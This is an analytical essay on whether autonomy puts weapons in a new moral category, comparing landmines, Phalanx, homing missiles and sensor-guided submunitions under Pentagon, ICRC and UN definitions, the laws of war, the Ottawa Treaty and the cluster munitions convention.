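# Earlier automated weapons and when autonomy changes a weapon's moral category

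## What target selection and moral category mean

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. To engage a target is to use force against it. Many older weapons fit this definition or come close. A landmine explodes when someone steps on it. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that detect incoming missiles and fire on them faster than any sailor could. Fighter pilots launch missiles that use their own radar to find aircraft too far away for the pilot to see. The political scientist Horowitz noted in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016) that if homing munitions count as selecting their targets, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War.

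People on both sides of the argument over AI in weapons appeal to this history. Some hold that an AI-guided drone is one more weapon in a long line and requires no new moral thinking. Others say that a machine that picks out whom to kill belongs in a different moral category from any gun or bomb. Both claims are hard to assess as stated because their terms are unclear. In October 2026 Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon officials or advisers, complained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that people use the same few terms for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without satellite navigation to a robot that decides on its own whom to kill. People also use "moral category" for at least three separate questions.

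### The human decisions in an attack

Whatever the weapon, people in government decide to fight and commanders work out what they want to hit. The differences between a rifle and a mine lie in four later decisions, made closer to the attack.

Many weapons have a target profile, a sensed pattern that triggers an attack, such as weight on a plate or the speed and radar signature of a missile. Choosing that pattern is the earliest decision, and engineers usually make it. Activation comes next. It is the human act, such as laying, switching on or launching the weapon, after which the weapon can attack without a further human decision. Target selection means settling which particular object or person the weapon will attack. Once an attack is under way, someone may or may not be able to stop it.

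The table shows who makes each decision for four weapons. Phalanx is the radar-guided gun that US Navy ships carry as a last defence against missiles. Guns of this type usually fire at targets that an operator has picked, but, as Horowitz describes, the operator can switch on an automatic mode when too many threats arrive at once. The table's entry for Phalanx describes that mode.

| Weapon | Designing the target profile | Activating the weapon | Selecting the particular target | Stopping the attack |
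|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | No profile; the shooter looks | Shooter, by pulling the trigger | Shooter | Shooter, until the shot |
| Landmine | Engineers | Soldier who lays and arms it | No human | No human, once someone treads on it |
| Phalanx (automatic mode) | Engineers | Operator, by switching the mode on | No human | Operator, with an override switch |
| Homing missile | Engineers | Pilot, by launching | Pilot, before launch | Usually no human after launch |

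Every row of the table includes a human decision. But the soldier who lays a mine decides only that someone or something heavy enough will set it off. Who does so depends on who walks there. Such mines are called victim-activated because the person harmed sets them off, by which time the soldier may be miles away or dead.

How long a weapon runs without anyone watching matters more than whether it can be called back. Nobody can call back a bullet, and few people think worse of rifles for it. But a bullet arrives almost at once, while a mine can lie in the ground for years, and in that time the soldiers may leave and farmers come back. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, emphasizes this gap. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that each attack by an autonomous weapon begins at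 activation, because that is the last point at which a person can judge whether the attack is lawful. On this view, the person activating the weapon must consider every strike it might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. The paper cites an existing treaty on mines in support, under which several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment a soldier puts the mine in place.

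People can specify a weapon's targets more or less closely. A pilot might see a group of enemy aircraft on radar and launch a missile at it. An operator might instead launch a Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area looking for a certain type of radar to destroy. Humans supply criteria in both cases, but only the pilot picks out particular objects. The Harpy's operator chooses a type of target and leaves the sensors to find one.

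Governments now draw the line in roughly this place. Under the December 2025 draft of the *Rolling Text*, written by a UN-backed group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS), a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. The group settled on a working description in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair then explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they have specified only a class of targets, and the system determines which members to attack, the system falls within the description.

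It is sometimes unclear whether a person has selected a target. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, one could argue either way about whether the commander selected those tanks. The case suggests that selection is a matter of degree and that a human choice can become outdated, but it hardly makes the pilot and the Harpy's operator alike.

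### The Pentagon's definitions

The best-known definitions of autonomous weapons come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can pick out and attack targets with no "further intervention by an operator." An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous weapon designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The operator can halt it but does not have to approve each shot. Phalanx in its automatic mode is the obvious example.

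A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The weapon may still track potential targets, rank them for the operator, time the shot or steer itself through the last part of its flight. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular flight of aircraft or flotilla, and not a general class, such as a model of tank.

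Fire-and-forget missiles need no guidance from the pilot after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if crews use them so that, as far as possible, only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how the pilot uses the missile. A pilot who launched the same missile into a stretch of sky in case something was there would not have selected a target.

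The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to a common shorthand in which a human is "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for the rest. It also notes that the categories depend mainly on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is, so a crude device can count as autonomous when a sophisticated one does not. The Altius, an American attack drone, can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, but according to Just Security its maker said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each strike. Used that way, it is semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms, but it might well fit the UN experts' description, which depends on what a system can do.

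By the bare wording of the directive a mine looks autonomous too. Once a soldier has armed it, it goes off under a particular person or vehicle with no operator involved. But the US Department of Defense put mines on a short list of things to which the directive does not apply, next to unguided munitions and unexploded ordnance, and gave no reason. The exclusion settles which weapons need the directive's special approvals. It does not show that a mine works differently from the weapons the directive covers. (In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports.)

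### "Automatic" and "autonomous"

Definitions also vary outside the Pentagon. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, though "unsophisticated" ones. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, call a landmine merely automatic because it pursues no goal and only reacts, as a mousetrap does. They hold that an autonomous system must be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal without another agent directly intervening. Both systems that follow fixed rules and systems that learn can meet this test.

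A comparison of twelve official definitions found little agreement. NATO defines an automated system as one that follows set rules to a predictable result, and an autonomous system as one that decides for itself and may be unpredictable. In 2017, Norway reserved "fully autonomous" for weapons not yet in service. It described existing weapons as highly automatic and tightly limited in where and when they operate. Britain's 2018 definition required a system to be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". France stated in 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

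These definitions use different criteria. The ICRC's depends on whether a human selects the target, and NATO's on how far anyone can predict the result. Britain's depended on whether the weapon had something close to comprehension. Given the same facts about the gun, Phalanx in automatic mode is clearly autonomous under the ICRC's definition but not under Britain's.

Politics also influences how people define autonomous weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard point out that a government with a very demanding definition can renounce these weapons while still building systems that most people would call autonomous weapons. The ICRC's broad definition also calls for caution. The ICRC wants a new treaty, and the ban on anti-personnel mines is among the best precedents for one. That precedent looks closer if mines already count as autonomous weapons.

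Still, the broad usage is better for comparing old weapons with new. Taddeo and Blanchard are right that a pressure plate and a computer that tracks missiles have little in common as machines. But whether that difference matters morally is disputed, and a definition that excludes mines would settle part of the dispute without argument.

### The basic rules of war

Much of the moral argument uses terms from international humanitarian law, which governs how people may fight. Its central rule is distinction, which allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. The rule protects civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC separates objects that are military by nature, such as warships and military radars, from ordinary objects that become military only through their use or purpose. These distinctions matter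 for target profiles because a warship is still a military objective an hour after the weapon is activated, but by then a farmhouse may no longer be in use as a firing position and a man with a rifle may have surrendered.

Proportionality is the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage expected. An attack can satisfy distinction and still break this rule. In Horowitz's example, a Harpy will destroy a radar whether it stands on a military base or on the roof of a school. An enemy military radar is a lawful target in either place, but the attack may well be disproportionate if there are children in the building, and the Harpy's target profile does not account for them.

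The law also distinguishes unlawful weapons from unlawful uses of lawful ones. A weapon is indiscriminate, and so unlawful whoever uses it, if it cannot be directed at a specific military objective or if its effects cannot be limited as the law requires. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but firing it blindly into a crowded street is an indiscriminate attack.

An older and stronger objection in philosophy is that a means of war is evil in itself (*malum in se*), meaning wrong however carefully people use it. Mass rape is the usual example, since a commander could not make it acceptable by choosing the victims well or by showing that it would shorten the war. Complaints about distinction or proportionality, by contrast, concern who gets hurt and how many, so better sensors or stricter orders might in principle resolve them.

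Critics of autonomous weapons make both sorts of complaint. Taddeo and Blanchard observe that future systems might meet the legal rules that present ones fail. The objection from human dignity would remain, which is that letting a machine determine who dies wrongs the person killed, even when that person is a lawful target and nobody else is hurt. This objection is close to saying that the weapons are evil in themselves, and greater accuracy could not answer it.

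A legal ban does not prove such a charge. States may ban a weapon because armies seldom take the care that would make it tolerable.

### Three questions in one phrase

Asking whether AI puts a weapon in a new moral category may be the same as asking whether it is still a weapon or has become an agent. A person uses a weapon and answers for what it does, whereas an agent acts and can itself have duties and deserve blame. At the UN in 2018, Israel insisted that humans always decide and that such weapons are "decided upon". Horowitz reports a similar view, that much of the worry about responsibility comes from picturing these systems as agents when they are tools. Computer scientists, including Taddeo and Blanchard, add to the confusion by calling almost any program that senses and responds an "agent". In that sense, the word doesn't imply that anyone could blame the program.

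Someone else who asks about moral category may assume that the thing is a weapon and want to know whether it is permissible or forbidden. Poison gas, for example, is a forbidden weapon. A weapon that is generally permissible may still need special limits on its targets and on where and when people use it. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict all the others. But it still considers all these systems weapons, and holds that humans always make the decision to attack with them.

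The landmine shows that the answer about permissibility can change while the other answers stay the same. States first treated mines as permissible weapons that needed restrictions and precautions. Later, faced with the harm to civilians, many of them adopted a full ban on anti-personnel mines, which placed duties on governments. The mine's mechanism had not changed, and nobody concluded that the mine had become an agent or that the blame had passed to it from the people who made and laid it.

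A ban on an AI weapon would therefore not show that it had become something other than a weapon. Calling a system "only a weapon" also doesn't mean that anyone may use it, since many states have banned anti-personnel mines, which are only weapons too.

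## Landmines and the charge of indiscriminate harm

Soldiers lay mines to slow attackers, to push them onto ground the defenders' guns cover, and to hold a front with fewer people. The fuse, the part that sets off the explosive, determines what happens when a victim approaches.

### How a fuse sets off a mine

The simplest fuses are mechanical. The PP Mi-D, a Czechoslovak anti-personnel mine, is a wooden box of TNT with a hinged lid, which rests on a pin that holds back a striker. When someone steps on the box, the lid forces out the pin and the striker hits the detonator. A tripwire triggers a mine by pulling, so a person who walks into the wire can set off a mine some distance away. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains that some mines throw a canister into the air that bursts and scatters fragments over whoever set off the mine and anyone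 else nearby.

Anti-vehicle mines, also called anti-tank mines, often have a stiffer pressure plate. The Chinese Type 72 takes about 300 kilograms to set off, so people can walk over it unharmed, but a bus or a loaded tractor would detonate it just as a tank would.

A magnetic-influence fuse can set off a mine without contact, when the metal in a large vehicle disturbs the magnetic field around it. According to the Open Source Munitions Portal, a database of weapons found in conflicts, the American BLU-91/B is a disc about 12 centimetres across that uses such a fuse to fire a shaped charge. Aircraft scatter it as part of a system called Gator. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the mine can also explode when civilians move it. Tilting the sensor probably changes the field it measures, much as a passing truck does.

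All these fuses react when a physical quantity crosses a threshold, but no such quantity identifies someone as a soldier. In *Navigating the Minefield*, a paper for the US Army War College, Bell (2025) makes the familiar point that a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. A pressure fuse has to work when a soldier puts only part of their weight on it, and a child's step can press just as hard. Engineers could raise the threshold to spare small children, but the mine would still react to farmers and to soldiers who have just surrendered, because they weigh as much as soldiers who are still fighting.

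Mine fuses can be selective when that helps the army laying the mines. In the Italian VS-1.6, air has to pass through a small hole and fill a bladder before the striker is released. A wheel presses for long enough to do this, but the shock of a nearby explosion doesn't, which makes it harder for the enemy to clear a path by blasting. Because the fuse responds only to how something presses on it, it can't distinguish a soldier's boot from a farmer's.

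### Four complaints against mines

Critics of mines usually make several complaints at once. *Understanding Landmines*, from FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, says in two sentences that mines fail to distinguish civilians from combatants and that they can lie in the ground for decades. It helps to ask separately whether each complaint would disappear if a human had to approve every explosion.

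The charge that landmines are indiscriminate comes closest to passing this test. Amnesty International USA's *Reversal of U.S. Landmine Ban Endangers Civilians and Undermines Human Rights Globally* (2025) calls anti-personnel mines "inherently indiscriminate". By contrast, a soldier can fire the M-18 Claymore, an American fragmentation mine, on command, and so can look first and hold fire if the figure on the path is a child. But the soldier's decision helps only because the soldier can see who is there. A soldier who fires a Claymore at a noise in the dark discriminates no better than a tripwire. A sensor that could reliably tell fighters from civilians would answer this complaint without any human approving the shot.

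Persistence is a separate problem, because a mine stays live after the reason for laying it has gone. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that at least 58 states and territories remain contaminated, some with mines from the world wars. After a ceasefire, there is no military advantage to weigh against civilian injuries, so any harm is excessive.

Weapons that humans aim can cause the same harm, because shells and bombs that fail to explode also lie in fields for years. GAO describes how, in the 1991 Gulf War, unexploded submunitions (the small bombs that a larger weapon scatters) could effectively turn an area into a minefield. People had chosen where to send all of these weapons, so requiring human approval of each attack would not have removed the problem, though it would stop a working mine from killing anyone after the forces that laid it had left.

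The user of a mine also loses control of it and may not know where it is. Mild flooding can move mines from their mapped positions, according to Amnesty International USA. This can also worry the army that laid them, and some American commanders in the Gulf War were reluctant to use mines on ground their own troops might have to cross.

Here no one makes the decision to stop, which is separate from the decision about whom to attack. In a 2025 memo, the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, told the armed services to consider barriers that commanders can activate remotely when an attack looms and deactivate when the threat subsides. Victims might still set off each explosion, but the barrier's owners would regain control over when it was dangerous, without selecting anyone to attack.

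The last complaint is that mines hurt people who pose no threat. Defenders could lawfully shoot an infantryman who steps on a mine while storming their trench, but a child who steps on one while collecting firewood threatens nobody. Harming the child is wrong whether or not a human decides to do it, and a sniper who knowingly shot the child would do something worse. People who lay mines rarely want to kill children, but they can often foresee that it will happen. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025.

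The objection from human dignity would be about the lack of a human decision to attack, but it is hard to find any trace of this objection in the early treaties.

### The Hague rules on sea mines

States agreed on rules for sea mines long before rules for land mines. A contact mine explodes when a hull touches it, whether the ship is a warship or a neutral merchant vessel. In the preamble to Hague Convention VIII of 1907, governments described sea routes as "the common highways of all nations" (US State Department text). They wrote that they could not yet forbid contact mines but would restrict their use in order to protect peaceful shipping.

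They forbade unanchored mines unless these became harmless within an hour after the person laying them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes once they had missed.

The rule on torpedoes covered weapons that a sailor had aimed at a particular ship. After a miss, a live torpedo is as dangerous to passing ships as a drifting mine, and the states required the same remedy for both. So they seem to have been worried about live explosives loose at sea, whether or not a person had picked the original target.

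An anchored mine, by contrast, could lawfully stay in place for months and then sink whichever ship struck it, without a person approving the sinking. States could not lay such mines off an enemy's coast solely to intercept commercial shipping. They had to take every possible precaution for peaceful vessels, warn shipowners of the danger zone once they stopped watching it, and do their utmost to remove the mines after the war.

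The convention had large gaps. States had to issue the warning only when military needs allowed, and those without suitable mines had to convert their stocks only as soon as possible. The rules bound no one unless every country in the war had joined. According to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, they have never strictly applied in any war since and do not cover modern influence mines, though they did shape customary law. The convention is therefore better evidence of governments' fears than of naval practice.

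### The 1996 limits on land mines

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons, included a protocol on land mines. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) extended the rules to civil wars. It banned anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors cannot find and made each party to a conflict responsible for clearing the mines it had laid, but it left victim-activated fuses lawful.

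The protocol treats indiscriminate use as a fault in how someone places a mine, so its rules apply to decisions people make before any victim appears. It forbids any placement that is not on or directed against a military objective, any means of delivery that cannot be directed at one, and any placement likely to cause excessive civilian harm. Soldiers must also take feasible precautions that account for the minefield's effects on local civilians for as long as it exists.

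In one respect the protocol does treat munitions differently depending on who sets them off. It defines a munition as a mine only if it is meant to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A hand-placed munition that a soldier fires, directly or by remote control, is an "other device" and is exempt from the requirements for detectability and self-destruction. This distinction could equally reflect a concern for human choice in its own right or a worry about persistence, since a device that only a soldier can fire does nothing once the soldier has left.

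The technical rules are strictest for anti-personnel mines that aircraft, rockets or artillery scatter from a distance. Soldiers can usually record only the approximate position of these mines, which may land on ground that the enemy holds. Each mine must have a mechanism that blows it up after a set time and a back-up that permanently disables it, for example when the fuse's battery runs flat. Manufacturers must design these mines so that no more than 10 percent fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

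Suppose an air force scatters 10,000 such mines. Up to 1,000 may fail to self-destruct in the first 30 days, but at most 10 may still function after 120 days. If 1,000 do fail, at least 990 of those must stop working by day 120, in most cases because the back-up disables them.

These are design standards, so a faulty batch of mines could perform worse. A mine that no longer functions may still contain its explosive. The Moscow Times' *US Cites Changing Russian Tactics as Reason for Reversing Landmine Policy* (2024) quotes Mary Wareham, a campaigner against mines, as saying that clearance teams have to treat any such object as something that may explode. The farmer who owns the field has little choice but to do the same.

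The rules for other mines are looser. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need self-destruction or neutralization, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible". For anti-personnel mines they already had, states could also put off meeting the new standards for up to nine years.

### The case for smart mines and fences

American officials have long argued that mines that expire answer the main humanitarian complaint. According to GAO, the Pentagon calls mines that stay active for years "dumb" and those that destroy themselves, typically after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, "smart". Under the Department of War's interim policy of December 2025, every mine that US forces use in combat must self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up. This is stricter than the amended protocol, which still allows long-lived mines in some places. According to the policy memo, mines that reliably expire in this way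 do not pose a long-term hazard.

In Duke University's *Dave Johnson on “Is the Virtue in the Weapon or the Cause?”* (2022), Johnson objects that supporters of an absolute ban give too little weight to what a defender facing invasion may need. A country resisting an invasion might save many of its own civilians with mines that later injure a few. This is a serious argument if the objection to mines is the amount of harm they do, but it would carry much less weight with someone who thought mines were evil in themselves.

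The case for smart mines depends on whether the timers work. In 2020, officials put the chance that an American anti-personnel mine would outlast its set period at 6 in a million (The Washington Times, 2020). The Gulf War gives some reason for doubt. The Pentagon claimed that 99.99 percent of smart mines self-destruct, so about 12 of the roughly 118,000 that US forces used there should have failed. But *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, by the watchdog group POGO, cites a clearance contractor that found 1,977 failed smart mines in one of Kuwait's seven sectors. Even if the other six contained none, the failure rate would be about 1.7 percent.

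The Department of Defense's *Reply by DoD to GAO Report* said the auditors had overstated the failure rate by mistaking other unexploded ordnance for mines. The auditors answered that the department had supplied no data against the contractor's main finding, that a very large number of American duds lay on the battlefield. A mine that fails to blow itself up may still be disabled by a dead battery, so the count doesn't show that nearly 2,000 mines could still kill someone who stepped on them, but it does make the claim of 99.99 percent very hard to believe.

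Another defence is that a fenced and guarded minefield can discriminate between soldiers and civilians even though the individual mines cannot. Under the amended protocol, soldiers may hand-lay anti-personnel mines that never expire, provided they mark the edge of the minefield, fence it or protect it in a similar way, and keep watch so that civilians stay out. Before abandoning the area, they must clear the mines or hand the area over to another state's forces that accept the same duties. Anyone can still set off the mines, but hardly anyone except attacking soldiers should come near them.

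That works while the guards are there. The protocol excuses an army from these duties if enemy action drives it from the area and makes them impossible to carry out. This exception is reasonable, but defenders lay minefields mainly where they expect an attack. The force that takes over must then maintain the protections as far as it can, perhaps without the maps. Fences are also of little use for mines that aircraft scatter behind enemy lines.

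### While the mine is live

Amnesty International USA replies that self-destructing mines are "equally indiscriminate" because the victim still triggers them. This is true of any live mine. Until it expires, a mine with a 15-day limit goes off under a child just as readily as one that will last for 50 years. It also self-destructs by exploding, regardless of who is nearby. But calling the two kinds equally indiscriminate leaves out how much less harm a mine can do if it really is gone within a month.

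The timer does not reduce the danger from a mine before it runs out. If all 10,000 scattered mines stay live for the full 30 days, they add up to 300,000 days of danger, counting each mine separately. The ten that may legally survive would take about 82 years to add as much. How many people get hurt depends on who is nearby, and civilians may have fled while the fighting lasts. Still, when the timers work, much of the remaining danger comes early, while the mines are working as intended.

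Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) cited images and media accounts from March 2026 suggesting that US forces had scattered Gator anti-vehicle mines in or near populated areas of Iran. According to CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*, Iranian state television said the devices had killed several people, and state media reported that some had exploded after people handled them. CBS could not verify the images. TWZ's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?* lists three settings for the mines' timers, the same ones US forces used in the Gulf War. If the reports are right, neither the timers nor fuses meant for vehicles protected villagers who picked up the mines soon after they fell.

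T. X. Hammes, a defence scholar, argues in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* that "smart" mines, which sense what kind of target is near, are less likely than older mines to hurt noncombatants. One of his examples is Captor, an American anti-submarine mine from 1979 that lay on the seabed and released a torpedo when its sensors confirmed a designated target in range. This is a real answer to the charge of indiscriminate harm, and it involves no human decision at the moment of attack. But a submarine is easier to identify as a military target than a fighter on a footpath is. Submarines are usually warships and few other things in the sea resemble them, while a fighter may look and weigh the same as a farmer.

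## What the Ottawa Treaty banned and what it left lawful

By 1996 many governments wanted to ban anti-personnel mines outright, but they could not get a ban through the talks that produced that year's amended protocol. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) explains that any new limit needed every state's agreement, and the states that used mines most would not agree to a ban. In October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by calling on governments to negotiate and sign a treaty banning the mines by the end of 1997. According to a United Nations (2010) history of the negotiations, Austria's delegates had brought a draft treaty to the conference, and it went out to governments worldwide the next month almost unchanged.

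In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, and it came into force in March 1999. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a network of charities that had pressed for a ban without exceptions, shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams. Because the negotiators had left the consensus talks, reluctant states could not block the ban, but they could decline to join it, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

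### The definition, phrase by phrase

In the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, as reproduced by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, though other members can vote to extend the clearance deadline. Each member may keep a small number of mines for training people in detection and clearance.

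Article 2 sets the scope of these prohibitions by defining an anti-personnel mine as one that will injure, kill or incapacitate at least one person and is "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person".

The 1996 protocol covers only mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, so a government could argue that a mine had some other main purpose. The Ottawa negotiators kept "designed" in their definition but left out "primarily".

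"Contact" covers a foot on a pressure plate or a shin against a tripwire. "Presence" and "proximity" cover fuses that react to someone nearby, for example by picking up footsteps through the ground. The phrase applies no matter how well the fuse tells people apart. A mine with a camera and software that recognized enemy soldiers almost perfectly and ignored everyone else would still explode because a person was there, so the treaty would ban it. The treaty also makes no exception for mines that expire, so even a mine that destroys itself after four hours is illegal for member states.

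"Of a person" leaves out mines that vehicles set off. The general definition of a mine narrows the ban further, because it covers only munitions designed for placement under, on or near the ground or another surface. A drone that flies after a soldier and explodes is therefore not a mine, even if software picked out the soldier. A mine that a drone drops is still a mine, however, and MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) describes this way of delivering them as a growing humanitarian concern. (MAG, the Mines Advisory Group, is a charity that clears mines.)

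### A Claymore with and without a tripwire

The Claymore, which stands above the ground and throws fragments in one direction, is the clearest example. Suppose a soldier sets one up beside a path to guard a camp, runs an electric cable back to a trench and waits there with the firing switch. Three people come up the path. The soldier sees that they are enemy fighters and presses the switch, and the current fires the detonator.

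The soldier fired because the fighters were there, but their presence did not set off the device. The Claymore therefore falls outside the treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. It also falls outside the general definition of a mine, which covers only munitions designed to be set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle.

The Ottawa Treaty permits Claymores that a soldier fires and prohibits Claymores set off by a tripwire. A soldier can convert the first kind into the second by disconnecting the cable, fitting a mechanical fuse and stretching a wire across the path. The explosive, the fragments and the position stay the same, but anyone who walks into the wire will now set off the Claymore. According to Human Rights Watch's *Claymore-Type Mines* (2004), a Claymore used this way "then meets the definition of an antipersonnel mine". *Claymore Mines* (2002),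 a paper from the ICBL's research project, Landmine Monitor, gives the same rule.

Whether the Claymore is legal under the treaty depends on how it is set off. If the soldier stays awake and watches the tripwire all night, ready to disconnect it should a child appear, the Claymore is still illegal, because the treaty makes no exception for supervision. If the wire only lights a lamp in the trench and the soldier then decides whether to press the switch, the device is lawful under the treaty, because the person on the path triggers a warning and not an explosion. It remains lawful under the treaty even if the soldier presses the switch every time the lamp comes on without looking, although such an attack could well break the rule of distinction.

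The word "designed" leaves a possible loophole, because a government could argue that a soldier who improvises a tripwire for a Claymore built to be fired by hand has not changed its design. Canada closed this loophole domestically with its *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act*, which covers any mine "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person's presence, proximity or contact.

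Human Rights Watch notes in *Claymore-Type and OZM-72 Command-Detonated Mines* (2006) that manufacturers often pack these mines with parts for both command detonation and tripwires. Compliance may therefore depend on which a soldier uses. Human Rights Watch wanted governments to permanently remove the tripwire parts and report that they had done so. In its 2004 count, 15 percent of the treaty's members kept Claymore-type mines, 17 percent did not, and the position of the other 68 percent was unknown.

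### Does the missing human decision explain the ban?

The Ottawa Treaty allows a Claymore mine that a soldier fires but bans one set off by a tripwire. With a tripwire, nobody decides to attack, nobody looks to see who is coming, and the mine stays dangerous after the soldier has left. Any of these differences could explain the ban, so the example doesn't show that the drafters objected specifically to killing without a human decision.

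Anti-vehicle mines fall under the Ottawa Treaty's definition of a mine, but the treaty leaves them lawful. They are also set off by their victims, can stay live for years, and kill whoever is in the vehicle. If the lack of a human decision had been enough to condemn a weapon, the ban would have covered them.

One might reply that the treaty specifically rejects weapons that a human body triggers. On this reading, a vehicle is an object and the people inside it are incidental. This fits the text better and resembles the ICRC's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and only restrict the others.

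Anti-handling devices, which set off a mine when somebody tampers with it, are a difficult case. The treaty states that fitting one to an anti-vehicle mine does not make it an anti-personnel mine, even though a person's touch triggers the explosion and the victim may be a civilian trying to clear a road. The treaty's definition requires an attempt to tamper with the mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb" it, so the reasoning may be that such victims have brought the danger on themselves. That is hard to accept when the victim is a child. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes the *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the ICBL's latest annual survey, as finding that children are more likely than adults to handle explosives deliberately, often because they mistake them for toys.

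The signatories say in the preamble that mines kill or maim hundreds of people every week, most of them civilians and many of them children, and keep refugees from going home. They also cite the principle of distinction and the rule against unnecessary suffering, but they do not mention that mines detonate without a human decision.

Victim activation by a person probably served as a practical marker for weapons that did a great deal of harm to civilians. An inspector can see how a fuse works by examining it, but cannot tell from a stockpile whether soldiers will fence their minefields or whether the timers will work properly. This would also explain why the treaty bans self-destructing mines, some of which might deserve an exemption if judged only by the harm they do. Critics consider the ban too broad. Singapore, which has not joined the treaty, told the UN in 2024 that a blanket ban may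 be counterproductive because states have a right to acquire arms for legitimate self-defence.

### The exemption for sensor-guided submunitions

The mine ban inspired the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, as MAG notes. This treaty bans shells, rockets and bombs that scatter explosive submunitions over an area. A gun crew chooses where and when to fire these weapons, and they work at once unless they malfunction. States still banned them because the submunitions cover a wide area and many fail to explode. Together, the two treaties suggest that the absence of a human decision is neither sufficient nor necessary for a ban.

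The 2008 convention also contains a surprising exemption. Under Article 2(2)(c), a munition does not count as a cluster munition if it meets all of the following conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to "detect and engage a single target object".
- Each has an electronic mechanism that makes it self-destruct.
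- Each has an electronic feature that makes it deactivate itself.

The stated purpose of these conditions is to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from unexploded submunitions.

A hypothetical artillery shell that would qualify for the exemption releases two submunitions of five kilograms each above a column of tanks. As they fall, each one scans the ground, finds a vehicle that matches its target profile and fires at it. If a submunition finds no target, it destroys itself, and if that mechanism fails, it goes dead. The gunner chooses the area and may know roughly what is in it, but the sensors determine which tank is hit, so the gunner is in much the same position as the operator of a Harpy.

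Under this exemption, target selection by machine counts in a weapon's favour. An older bomblet explodes where it lands without selecting a target, so adding a sensor can reduce the harm to bystanders. Anyone who thinks machine selection is wrong in itself has to explain why so many states made it one of the conditions for an exemption in a humanitarian treaty.

The sensor clause in the exemption for cluster munitions covers target *objects*, so it lends no support to weapons that select people. Sensors are only one of the exemption's five conditions, so a shell with forty small submunitions would be banned however well each of them could recognize a tank. An exempt submunition searches for only moments, whereas a mine may wait for years. The exemption also only means that a munition doesn't count as a cluster munition. A commander who fired an exempt shell at a road full of buses would still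 have to answer for it under the ordinary rules of distinction and proportionality.

### The ban's record

By late 2025, 94 members of the Ottawa Treaty had finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, according to ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025*. Thirty-two members have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026, as Global Rift reports.

Casualties have nonetheless been rising. *Landmine Monitor 2026* reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020. That was 10 percent more than in 2024, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). At least 1,955 of the victims died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian news report. About 84 percent of the casualties were civilians, and half of those were children.

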